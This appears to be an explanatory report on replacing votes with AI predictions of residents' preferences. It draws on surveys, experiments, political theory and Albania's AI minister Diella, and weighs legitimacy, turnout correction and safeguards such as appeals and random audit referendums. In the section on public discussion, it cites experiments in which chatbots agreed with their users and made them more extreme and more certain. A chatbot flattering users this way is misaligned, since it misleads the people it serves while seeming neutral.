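| 2025 | Choosing between an imperfect human boss and a flawless AI | 90% prefer the human |

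These questions are too different to show a trend. König warns that the 2021 question may have appealed to people who simply wanted a smaller parliament. The 2024 question is about an AI proxy, and the figure covers only young people. This survey covered more than 3,000 people in ten countries, and 67% feared hackers could alter election results (Euronews, 2024). So some of those who wouldn't trust a voting app may be worried about hacking, and might accept a proxy they knew was secure and accurate.

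The 2025 question comes closest to assuming that the AI's output is correct, and nine out of ten people still preferred the human. But the question is about bosses, and people may want kindness from a boss, which they don't need from a vote count. They may also have doubted that any AI could be flawless.

### When AI assists and when it decides

Starke and Lünich studied this difference in an experiment with 572 people. They compared three ways of setting the European Union's annual budget: politicians decide alone, an AI system decides alone, or politicians choose among the AI's proposals. Participants rated each on how democratic it was, on the decision-making process and on the results.

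Participants considered the politicians alone the most democratic. They rated politicians who chose among AI proposals no differently from politicians alone on the process and the results. They tended to see the AI that decided alone as illegitimate. People therefore seem to care whether a human makes the final decision, at least for a large public budget. However, this AI made its own decision and didn't predict anyone's vote. Starke and Lünich doubted that decisions would seem more democratic if they were based on automated monitoring of public opinion, but they didn't test this.

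AI can also put people off when it only assists. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person saw six of twelve tasks, three assigned at random to an AI and three to humans. When a task was assigned to an AI, people's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower and their rating of the deliberation's quality was 0.29 points lower. Both effects are small (about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations).

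The penalty depended on what people already thought of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's estimates imply that interest would fall by about 0.47 points for someone one standard deviation more worried about AI's risks than average, and by 0.13 points for someone one standard deviation less worried. If the town used AI to run its citizens' assembly, residents who distrust AI might be more likely to stay away. The members would then no longer resemble the town, which would damage the assembly's legitimacy as well as its reputation.

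People particularly disliked having AI summarise arguments and aggregate opinions, which many researchers consider its most useful contributions. They minded AI fact-checking no more than human fact-checking. But they had only read descriptions of these uses, whereas people who used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience may make people more favourable, but add that most people deciding whether to join such a process won't have any.

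The study by Anthis and colleagues comes closest to comparing an AI proxy with an AI that decides. Participants preferred the proxy to a single AI system that wrote the budget alone. That system had also interviewed them, so being heard was apparently not enough to make them like it as much. However, the two could produce different budgets, so participants may partly have been rating the budgets rather than how they were decided.

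### Accepting a decision after losing

Political scientists use the term *losers' consent* for people's willingness to accept as legitimate an outcome they didn't want. Lazar and Manuali include this under conciliation, and it matters for Inés, who would have voted to keep Hill School open. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues tested two tools that might increase losers' consent, with 181 online participants in the United States.

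The first tool was a 45-minute spoken interview in which an AI asked people about their lives and their views on work. The second was a chart of people who had given such interviews, placed by how strongly a language model predicted they would support a proposal. Viewers could click on a person to hear recordings from their interview. The team randomly assigned participants to get both tools, only the interview, only the chart, or neither, with 42 to 48 people in each group.

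All the participants voted on three proposals, including one to raise the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. Each time, they then saw a result that went against their vote. For participants who saw the chart, the team chose the people shown on it so that their average predicted support matched the result.

Among people who hadn't been interviewed, those who saw the chart trusted the decision more (by 0.71 standard deviations), felt they understood it better (0.77) and were more willing to abide by it (0.34, though this result is less certain). The interview made people feel more heard but didn't significantly increase their trust. It also reduced the chart's effect on trust from 0.71 to about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees may have felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If so, a town that interviewed residents to build AI proxies might find the losers harder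 to satisfy.

The participants' votes had no effect on the results, because the team had arranged for everyone to lose. The chart still made people trust those results more. A council could use a similar chart to help residents understand an honest referendum, or to win acceptance for a decision it had already made.

The experiment can't show how people feel about having their votes predicted. No group saw the recordings without the predictions. Everyone cast a vote, and no group learned that a prediction had replaced its votes. In follow-up interviews, participants wanted AI to collect and summarise people's views but not to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

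### Whether people just want to win

People may accept a procedure because it gives them what they want. One participant in Fulay and colleagues' experiment said that a decision in their favor would mean "they must have listened", but that they wouldn't feel heard if the decision went against them. Everyone in the experiment lost, so there were no winners to compare with the losers.

Engel describes a relevant experiment, which did not involve AI, that he published with Luigi Mittone and Azzurra Morreale in 2024. Participants earned a fixed income by doing tedious work and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax. The tax went to organisations on a list of ten, chosen so that most participants would like some and not others. By default, a random draw decided which organisation got the money. Participants could pay a small part of their earnings to switch to a system that gave them a say. In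 one version, the most popular organisation got everything. In another, the top three shared the money, and in a third, each organisation's share grew with its votes.

The more influence a system gave people, the more they would pay for it and the better they complied with the tax. Most participants also believed, correctly, that others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. So Engel and his co-authors concluded that people were buying influence to get the money to where they wanted it, rather than because they valued having a say in itself.

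If this is right, it supports the case for predictors. A perfect predictor would send the money to the same organisations, so people who cared only about where the money went should be equally happy with the predictor. But in the experiment the alternative to having a say was a random draw, so anyone who bought influence was also buying a result they expected to like better. The experiment doesn't show what they would have paid for a real vote if a machine had already offered them the same result for free.

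For the same reason, a poll taken after the school closes could mislead the council. Suppose the council closes Hill on the basis of a correct forecast, and the closure is accepted by 80% of the 5,200 residents who wanted it but only 30% of the 4,800 who opposed it. The council could then report that 5,600 residents, or 56%, accept the decision, although 70% of its opponents do not. If a referendum would have persuaded 60% of the opponents to accept the same closure, 1,440 more of them would have accepted it than did after the forecast.

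### Trust in AI or distrust of politicians

König tested whether people support replacing politicians with AI because they think well of AI or because they think badly of politicians. Distrust of politicians explained little of the support. Respondents who were less satisfied with how democracy was working were slightly more supportive, but those who felt alienated from politics were no more supportive than others once König accounted for their other attitudes.

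General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for using it in administration or to assist politicians. Its effect on support for replacing politicians was less than half as large, and people's ideas about democracy mattered more there. Support was lower among people who valued open disagreement and the chance to contest decisions, and higher among those who thought politics should simply give people what they currently want and those happy to leave politics to professional politicians. Wanting experts to govern made no clear difference, perhaps because people who want this are thinking of human experts.

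König also found less support among people with a populist idea of democracy, who think politics should carry out the single true will of the people. He had expected this, because an AI that calculates the best decision doesn't follow that will. A predictor might appeal to them more, since its operators would claim that it does exactly what the people want, but König didn't ask about such a system.

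These are correlations from one country, and König collected his data before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Together, the attitudes and personal characteristics he measured explained only 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians. People who prefer an AI to an unpopular parliament may still prefer a referendum to an AI. A stand-in for the school vote would take power from the residents themselves, so distrust of politicians would be a reason to keep the vote.

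### An experiment to separate the three

None of these studies compares an AI that predicts people's own votes with one that makes its own decision and one that assists people who then vote. Researchers could make that comparison by adapting the experiment with the ten organisations. Groups of participants would earn real money for an organisation, and each group would choose the recipient in one of four ways:

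- Members vote without any AI.
- Members read an AI's summary of the arguments and then vote.
- An AI predicts each member's vote from an earlier interview, and the totals decide.
- An AI chooses the organisation it judges best and gives its reasons.

The researchers would ask every participant beforehand to rate all ten organisations, as part of a longer questionnaire. They would keep the ratings from the AI, because otherwise the ratings would work much like votes. They could then use the ratings to identify who had lost and to check the predictions. They should compare only losers, and only between groups that ended up with the same organisation, so that people's feelings about the result don't distort the comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two of the procedures, they would need about 400 losing participants per procedure.

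Half the participants could also learn how often the AI had been right before. If losers rejected the AI only when they didn't know its record, better evidence of its accuracy might persuade them to accept it. If they still rejected it when they knew it had never been wrong, they would have to be objecting to something other than its errors.

Participants give up nothing by answering a questionnaire, so the researchers should also let them pay for a real vote in place of the prediction. A participant who believes the predictor is always right can't expect the vote to change where the money goes. If she pays anyway, she must value something about voting besides its result.

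## Weighing process against outcome in particular designs

Even if voting has some value apart from its result, the town still has to decide how much that value should count against a predictor's benefits, such as lower costs. The town could combine these two kinds of reason in at least three ways.

On a *constraint view*, no gain can outweigh the residents' right to decide. If closing a school requires a vote, the council may not skip it, however much money that would save. The constraint covers only decisions that residents have a right to make, so someone who holds this view could still let a predictor set the bus timetable.

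On a *trade-off view*, losing the vote is a real cost, but a large enough gain can make up for it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed another combination in 2009. As Lazar and Manuali describe it, she holds that democracy is valuable in itself only if it is also valuable for what it brings about. Similarly, people enjoy cooking a meal with friends for its own sake, but it would lose its point if nobody could eat the food.

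Anderson's condition determines when the value of voting counts, but not how much, so someone who accepts it could treat that value as a constraint or as one side of a trade-off. The condition also doesn't specify what to compare the results of voting with. Referendums that choose the better option 14 times out of 20 do better than a coin toss, but they add nothing to a perfect predictor of the votes, which would make the same 14 good choices for less money. If being redundant means that voting has no value for its results, then it has no value in itself either, and the predictor is the better choice. It seems more plausible that voting meets the condition as long as it works reasonably well, just as cooking with friends still has a point when a restaurant could have delivered the same meal.

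### Saving money and correcting for turnout

Suppose the school referendum would cost the town 60,000 dollars and a forecast would cost 10,000, and both would lead to closing Hill School. On a constraint view, the town must hold the referendum. Anderson's condition also favours the referendum, since the expense doesn't stop it from choosing well. On a trade-off view, the forecast would save five dollars per resident but take away the town's say over a decision that lasts decades, which looks like a bad trade. If the town faced 20 such questions a year, however, forecasts would save it a million dollars, and it might reasonably vote on the few most important questions and use forecasts for the rest.

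The disagreement is sharper if poorer residents vote less often. In this version of the example, 40% of poorer residents and 80% of better-off residents vote, and within each group, people on both sides vote at the same rate.

| | Poorer residents | Better-off residents | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to close Hill | 2,800 | 2,400 | 5,200 |
| Want to close River | 1,200 | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| Vote to close Hill | 1,120 | 1,920 | 3,040 |
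| Vote to close River | 480 | 2,880 | 3,360 |

The referendum would close River, while a predictor that counted everyone would close Hill. The case for the predictor is now partly about equality. Revel and Pénigaud say that perhaps the greatest weakness of majority rule is that equal participation doesn't guarantee everyone equal consideration.

On a constraint view, it matters why poorer residents stay at home. If the polls close before their shifts end, the referendum itself denies them a fair opportunity to vote. But the remedy would be longer opening hours or postal ballots, not the predictor, which would take the vote away from everyone, including the 1,600 poorer residents who did turn out.

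A trade-off view could well support using the predictor, especially if closing River would harm poorer children for years. Anderson's condition might support it too. If low turnout regularly led the town to neglect its poorer residents, voting would no longer work well, and its value in itself might no longer count. Someone who accepts her condition could therefore keep the referendum when the predictor only saves money, but give it up when voting leads to such neglect and nothing else raises turnout.

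The correction also has a drawback, because it assigns votes to 3,600 people who cast none. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes a smaller version of this problem on Polis, a platform where people approve or reject one another's short statements. Before Polis maps the participants' opinions, it fills in each missing answer with the average for that statement. Grossi points out that this attributes attitudes to people who never agreed to them. Some of the town's absent voters may also have abstained on purpose, for example because they have no children and wanted to leave the choice to those who do.

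### Who has the last word

The town has options between ignoring a forecast and obeying it. It could give AI any of five roles, which differ in who makes the final decision.

| Role of the AI | Who has the last word | Main problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast binds the council | Nobody, unless someone can change the predictor or the law | Residents can't overrule it |
| The forecast takes effect unless enough residents object | Residents who organise in time | Silence may not mean agreement |
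| Residents vote on whether to accept the forecast | Voters | Someone else chose the proposal |
| The council treats the forecast as advice | The council | Councillors may follow it automatically |
| AI only informs public discussion | Whoever decided before | AI may distort what people hear |

Revel and Pénigaud argue against binding uses of AI under the heading "Bending or binding?" They start by asking why, if voting captures what people want only imperfectly, we shouldn't replace it with something more precise.

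One objection to replacing voting with an AI system is that everyone must be able to see the rules for transferring power, and see that everyone else can see them too. Voters know that each of them counts as one, but an AI system that reads people's opinions assigns its own numbers to those opinions through a process that hardly anyone can interpret, so people can't give informed consent to it. Another objection is that citizens need someone who can answer for a decision. Courts and elected officials have positions that others can hold them to, whereas a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any choice and bears no liability for it.

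Their last argument concerns deference. Citizens normally give their rulers authority on certain conditions and can withdraw it. If people believed that an AI system's judgement was better than anyone's, nobody would seem qualified to reject it, and its authority would become unconditional.

The first two arguments lose some of their force if everyone knows that the system is always right and the council answers for using it. The argument about deference gets stronger, because a perfect record makes it harder to defend rejecting the system's answer. But this argument applies more to a justifier than to a predictor, because a resident can accept that 5,200 people would vote to close Hill and still say that those voters would be making a mistake.

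### Objections, ratification and advice

Suppose any 500 residents could force a referendum within 30 days of a forecast. This would answer much of Inés's complaint about power, because she could collect signatures instead of depending on the council. Even a defender of the constraint view might accept it if signatures were easy to collect, since the predictor would settle only the questions that few people wanted to contest.

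However, this right conflicts with the correction for turnout. If the predictor announced that Hill would close, opponents could force a referendum and, with the turnout in the example, win it by 3,360 votes to 3,040. People who are too busy to vote are probably too busy to organise a petition. The town therefore has to decide whether the forecast or the referendum result should prevail.

Asking residents to ratify a forecast gives them the final decision on every question. If the choice is between only two schools, this saves no effort, because voting on the forecast takes as much effort as voting on the schools. Ratification is more useful when the predictor has chosen one of 40 possible bus networks, which residents could hardly rank themselves. But whoever decides what happens after a rejection then has a lot of power. If rejection means keeping the present, much worse network, residents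 may accept a proposal that they would have ranked tenth.

If the forecast is only advice, the council needs a safeguard against following it out of habit. Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, proposes a procedure for ethical decisions in which AI may help people find options but its output never counts as a justification. People choose the guiding principle, and the AI helps them turn it into step-by-step rules they can check. A separate committee then debates the rules without the AI and records every reason and dissent under the name of the person who gave it.

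Such records would help the town tell whether councillors who always followed the predictor were still thinking. Under Rivelli's restriction, a councillor may still cite an accurate forecast as evidence of what residents want, as long as she gives her own reason why their wishes should settle the matter.

### Keeping AI in the public discussion

Lazar and Manuali go further and would keep language models well away from formal decisions. They argue that a procedure for settling conflicts between people's interests must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. A majority vote meets these requirements if a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities. They say language models don't meet them now and perhaps never will.

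Lazar and Manuali see a better role for the models in the informal public sphere, where people talk about politics without making binding decisions. A model could translate a debate for residents who struggle with the national language, explain complicated rules, or rank social media posts in ways that discourage extremism. They would also welcome AI-supported forums where citizens learn what others think, as long as the forums don't settle disagreements.

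Discussion may also improve the question. Revel and Pénigaud point out that organisers tend to frame a citizens' assembly's question in advance. If residents could write freely about the schools and an AI summarised what they wrote, the summary might show that many would prefer higher taxes to either closure, which a predictor limited to Hill or River could not show.

An AI system that only informs people can still mislead them. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites experiments in which chatbots that agreed with their users made them more extreme and more certain. The users saw bias only in chatbots that disagreed with them. A resident who asks a chatbot whether Hill should close could therefore become more confident without learning anything. She would still have her vote, and her neighbours could still try to persuade her.

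### What opacity costs

Grossi and Enríquez et al. both want software to help far more people deliberate, but they disagree about how much it matters that people can't follow how the software works. Grossi considers a democratic decision transparent when others can easily repeat the process that led to it. He argues that large language models have too many internal parameters for anyone to do this, and that a result nobody can replicate can't be justified to a user. There will therefore always be a *legitimacy trade-off*. He suggests that designers should perhaps prefer a simpler algorithm even if it performs worse, except where legitimacy matters less, as in frequent, low-stakes decisions.

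A town with a copy of the model could often rerun it and get the same result. Grossi's objection is therefore stronger if "replicate" means that a person can follow the calculation, as a resident can when clerks count ballots.

Enríquez and colleagues treat transparency as a means to other ends, mainly equality and people's freedom to make up their own minds. They note that a system could be completely open about how it works and still manipulate people. Their most important distinction is between AI that helps people reason and AI that reasons for them. They would let AI find agreement among statements that participants wrote, but see a risk that AI will replace deliberation if it writes the consensus statement itself. Their safeguards include having people validate AI output and offering several options instead of one recommendation.

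Grossi and Enríquez and colleagues would judge some designs for the town differently. Suppose the predictor used only published weights for bus times and savings, so that any resident with a spreadsheet could reproduce its forecast. That would satisfy Grossi's demand for replication, but if the forecast were binding, Enríquez and colleagues would still object that it replaced the residents' judgement. If an opaque language model instead summarised the assembly's discussion and the members then corrected the summary, Enríquez and colleagues could accept the arrangement, while Grossi would still consider the opacity a drawback.

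Opacity matters most when people have no other way to check a system's output. Assembly members can compare a summary with what they remember saying, but they can't compare a forecast with a vote that never took place. If everyone knew that the forecast was right, transparency would add little to their confidence in it, but they could still object that nobody in town had made the decision.

### Albania's AI minister

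In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Diella had until then been a virtual assistant on the government's website. It would have replaced the judgement of officials, not a public vote, but on paper its decisions would have been final. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government gave no details about human oversight.

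The system's legal position was unclear from the start. El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* reports that Diella received the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence in the cabinet that parliament approved on 18 September 2025. It has no ministry, staff or budget, and the government never named a person as legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional, as MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports, and later asked the Constitutional Court who should bear that responsibility.

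Diella's powers appear to have been much smaller than its title suggested. MIR Online reports that the government would not leave procurement to Diella alone. A year after the appointment, El País relayed the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network's finding that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. None of these reports describes a tender that Diella decided, so the case provides no evidence of how well such a system would choose.

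ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging by the agency that developed Diella. According to El País, they suspect its officials of steering contracts worth tens of millions of euros to a criminal group and have charged its director, but nothing suggests that anyone used Diella to do this. Because the agency also runs Diella, companies would have good reason to worry about who could alter its choices, even if those choices were flawless.

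Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says that, contrary to what was said when he first proposed the idea, the process won't be hidden behind Diella's screen, and anyone with concerns will be able to check it manually. A manual check would help a losing bidder find out whether the system had scored her offer correctly. She would also need to know which official could correct a mistake, and she can't learn that from the title of minister.

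### Which safeguards help

The town could make a stand-in more acceptable with manual checks, reversible decisions, appeals, occasional real votes, expiry dates or a restriction to minor questions.

*Reversibility* limits the harm from a bad decision. If a new bus timetable leaves pupils waiting in the rain, the town can change it within weeks. A school closure is harder to undo, but the town could keep Hill's building for two years before selling it. Rivelli would require those who adopt a measure to monitor its effects, and to revise or revoke it if the effects differ from those used to justify it. But reversing a closure can't give a pupil back the year she lost at her old school, and none of these safeguards answers the complaint that residents should have made the decision themselves.

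An *appeal* lets people correct the system when it misrepresents them. Inés could use one if a predictor wrongly counted her as wanting Hill closed. But if the predictor were perfect, she would always lose an appeal that was only about accuracy. To answer her complaint about power, the town would have to let her argue that a question was unsuitable for prediction, or demand a vote on it.

*Random real votes* would work as audits of the predictor. Suppose the town faces 20 questions a year. It seals the predictor's forecast for each one, then draws four by lot and holds binding referendums on them. With the costs above, the town would still save $760,000 of the $1 million. If someone tampered with the predictor to reverse one result a year, the audits would have a 20% chance of exposing it each year and a 67% chance over five years. The town has to seal the forecasts before the draw, because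 someone who knew which questions would go to a vote could tamper only with the others.

Even after 20 audits without an error, the town could be 95% confident only that the predictor was wrong on fewer than about 14% of questions. The audits also couldn't test a correction for turnout. In the example, the real vote would close River, so the town would record the forecast that Hill should close as an error, even though the correction was meant to count people who didn't vote. The town could check a second forecast covering only likely voters, but no referendum can check the predictions for people who stay at home.

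Audits could also restore some of what residents lose when voting stops. If the town drew the lots only a week before each decision, both sides would have reason to campaign on every question, and somebody would have to answer Inés's arguments. The town would have to prepare for many ballots that it never held, which would reduce the saving. Residents would still have no vote on the 16 questions that the town didn't draw, so audits don't satisfy a constraint view. Audits also don't help where the real process has no single result to predict.

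Expiry dates, such as a new referendum every four years, mean that the predictor's supporters have to organise and win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to organise to abolish it. They don't address complaints about decisions made in the meantime. An expiry date on a single decision also works only if the decision can lapse, so it would work for a parking charge that ends after two years but not for the sale of a school.

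*Low stakes* make bypassing a vote less harmful. On a trade-off view, that is enough to justify using the predictor if it offers something worthwhile. On a constraint view, low stakes matter only if residents have no right to decide the question. Someone also has to judge what counts as minor. Moving a bus stop 200 metres is trivial for most residents, but it may keep a wheelchair user at home, so she should be able to stop the predictor from deciding the question. Small decisions can also add up. If a predictor sets every route and departure time, it effectively decides which parts of town have a usable bus service. The town could limit this by having residents vote on the transport budget and a minimum service for each neighbourhood, and letting the predictor choose the times within those limits.
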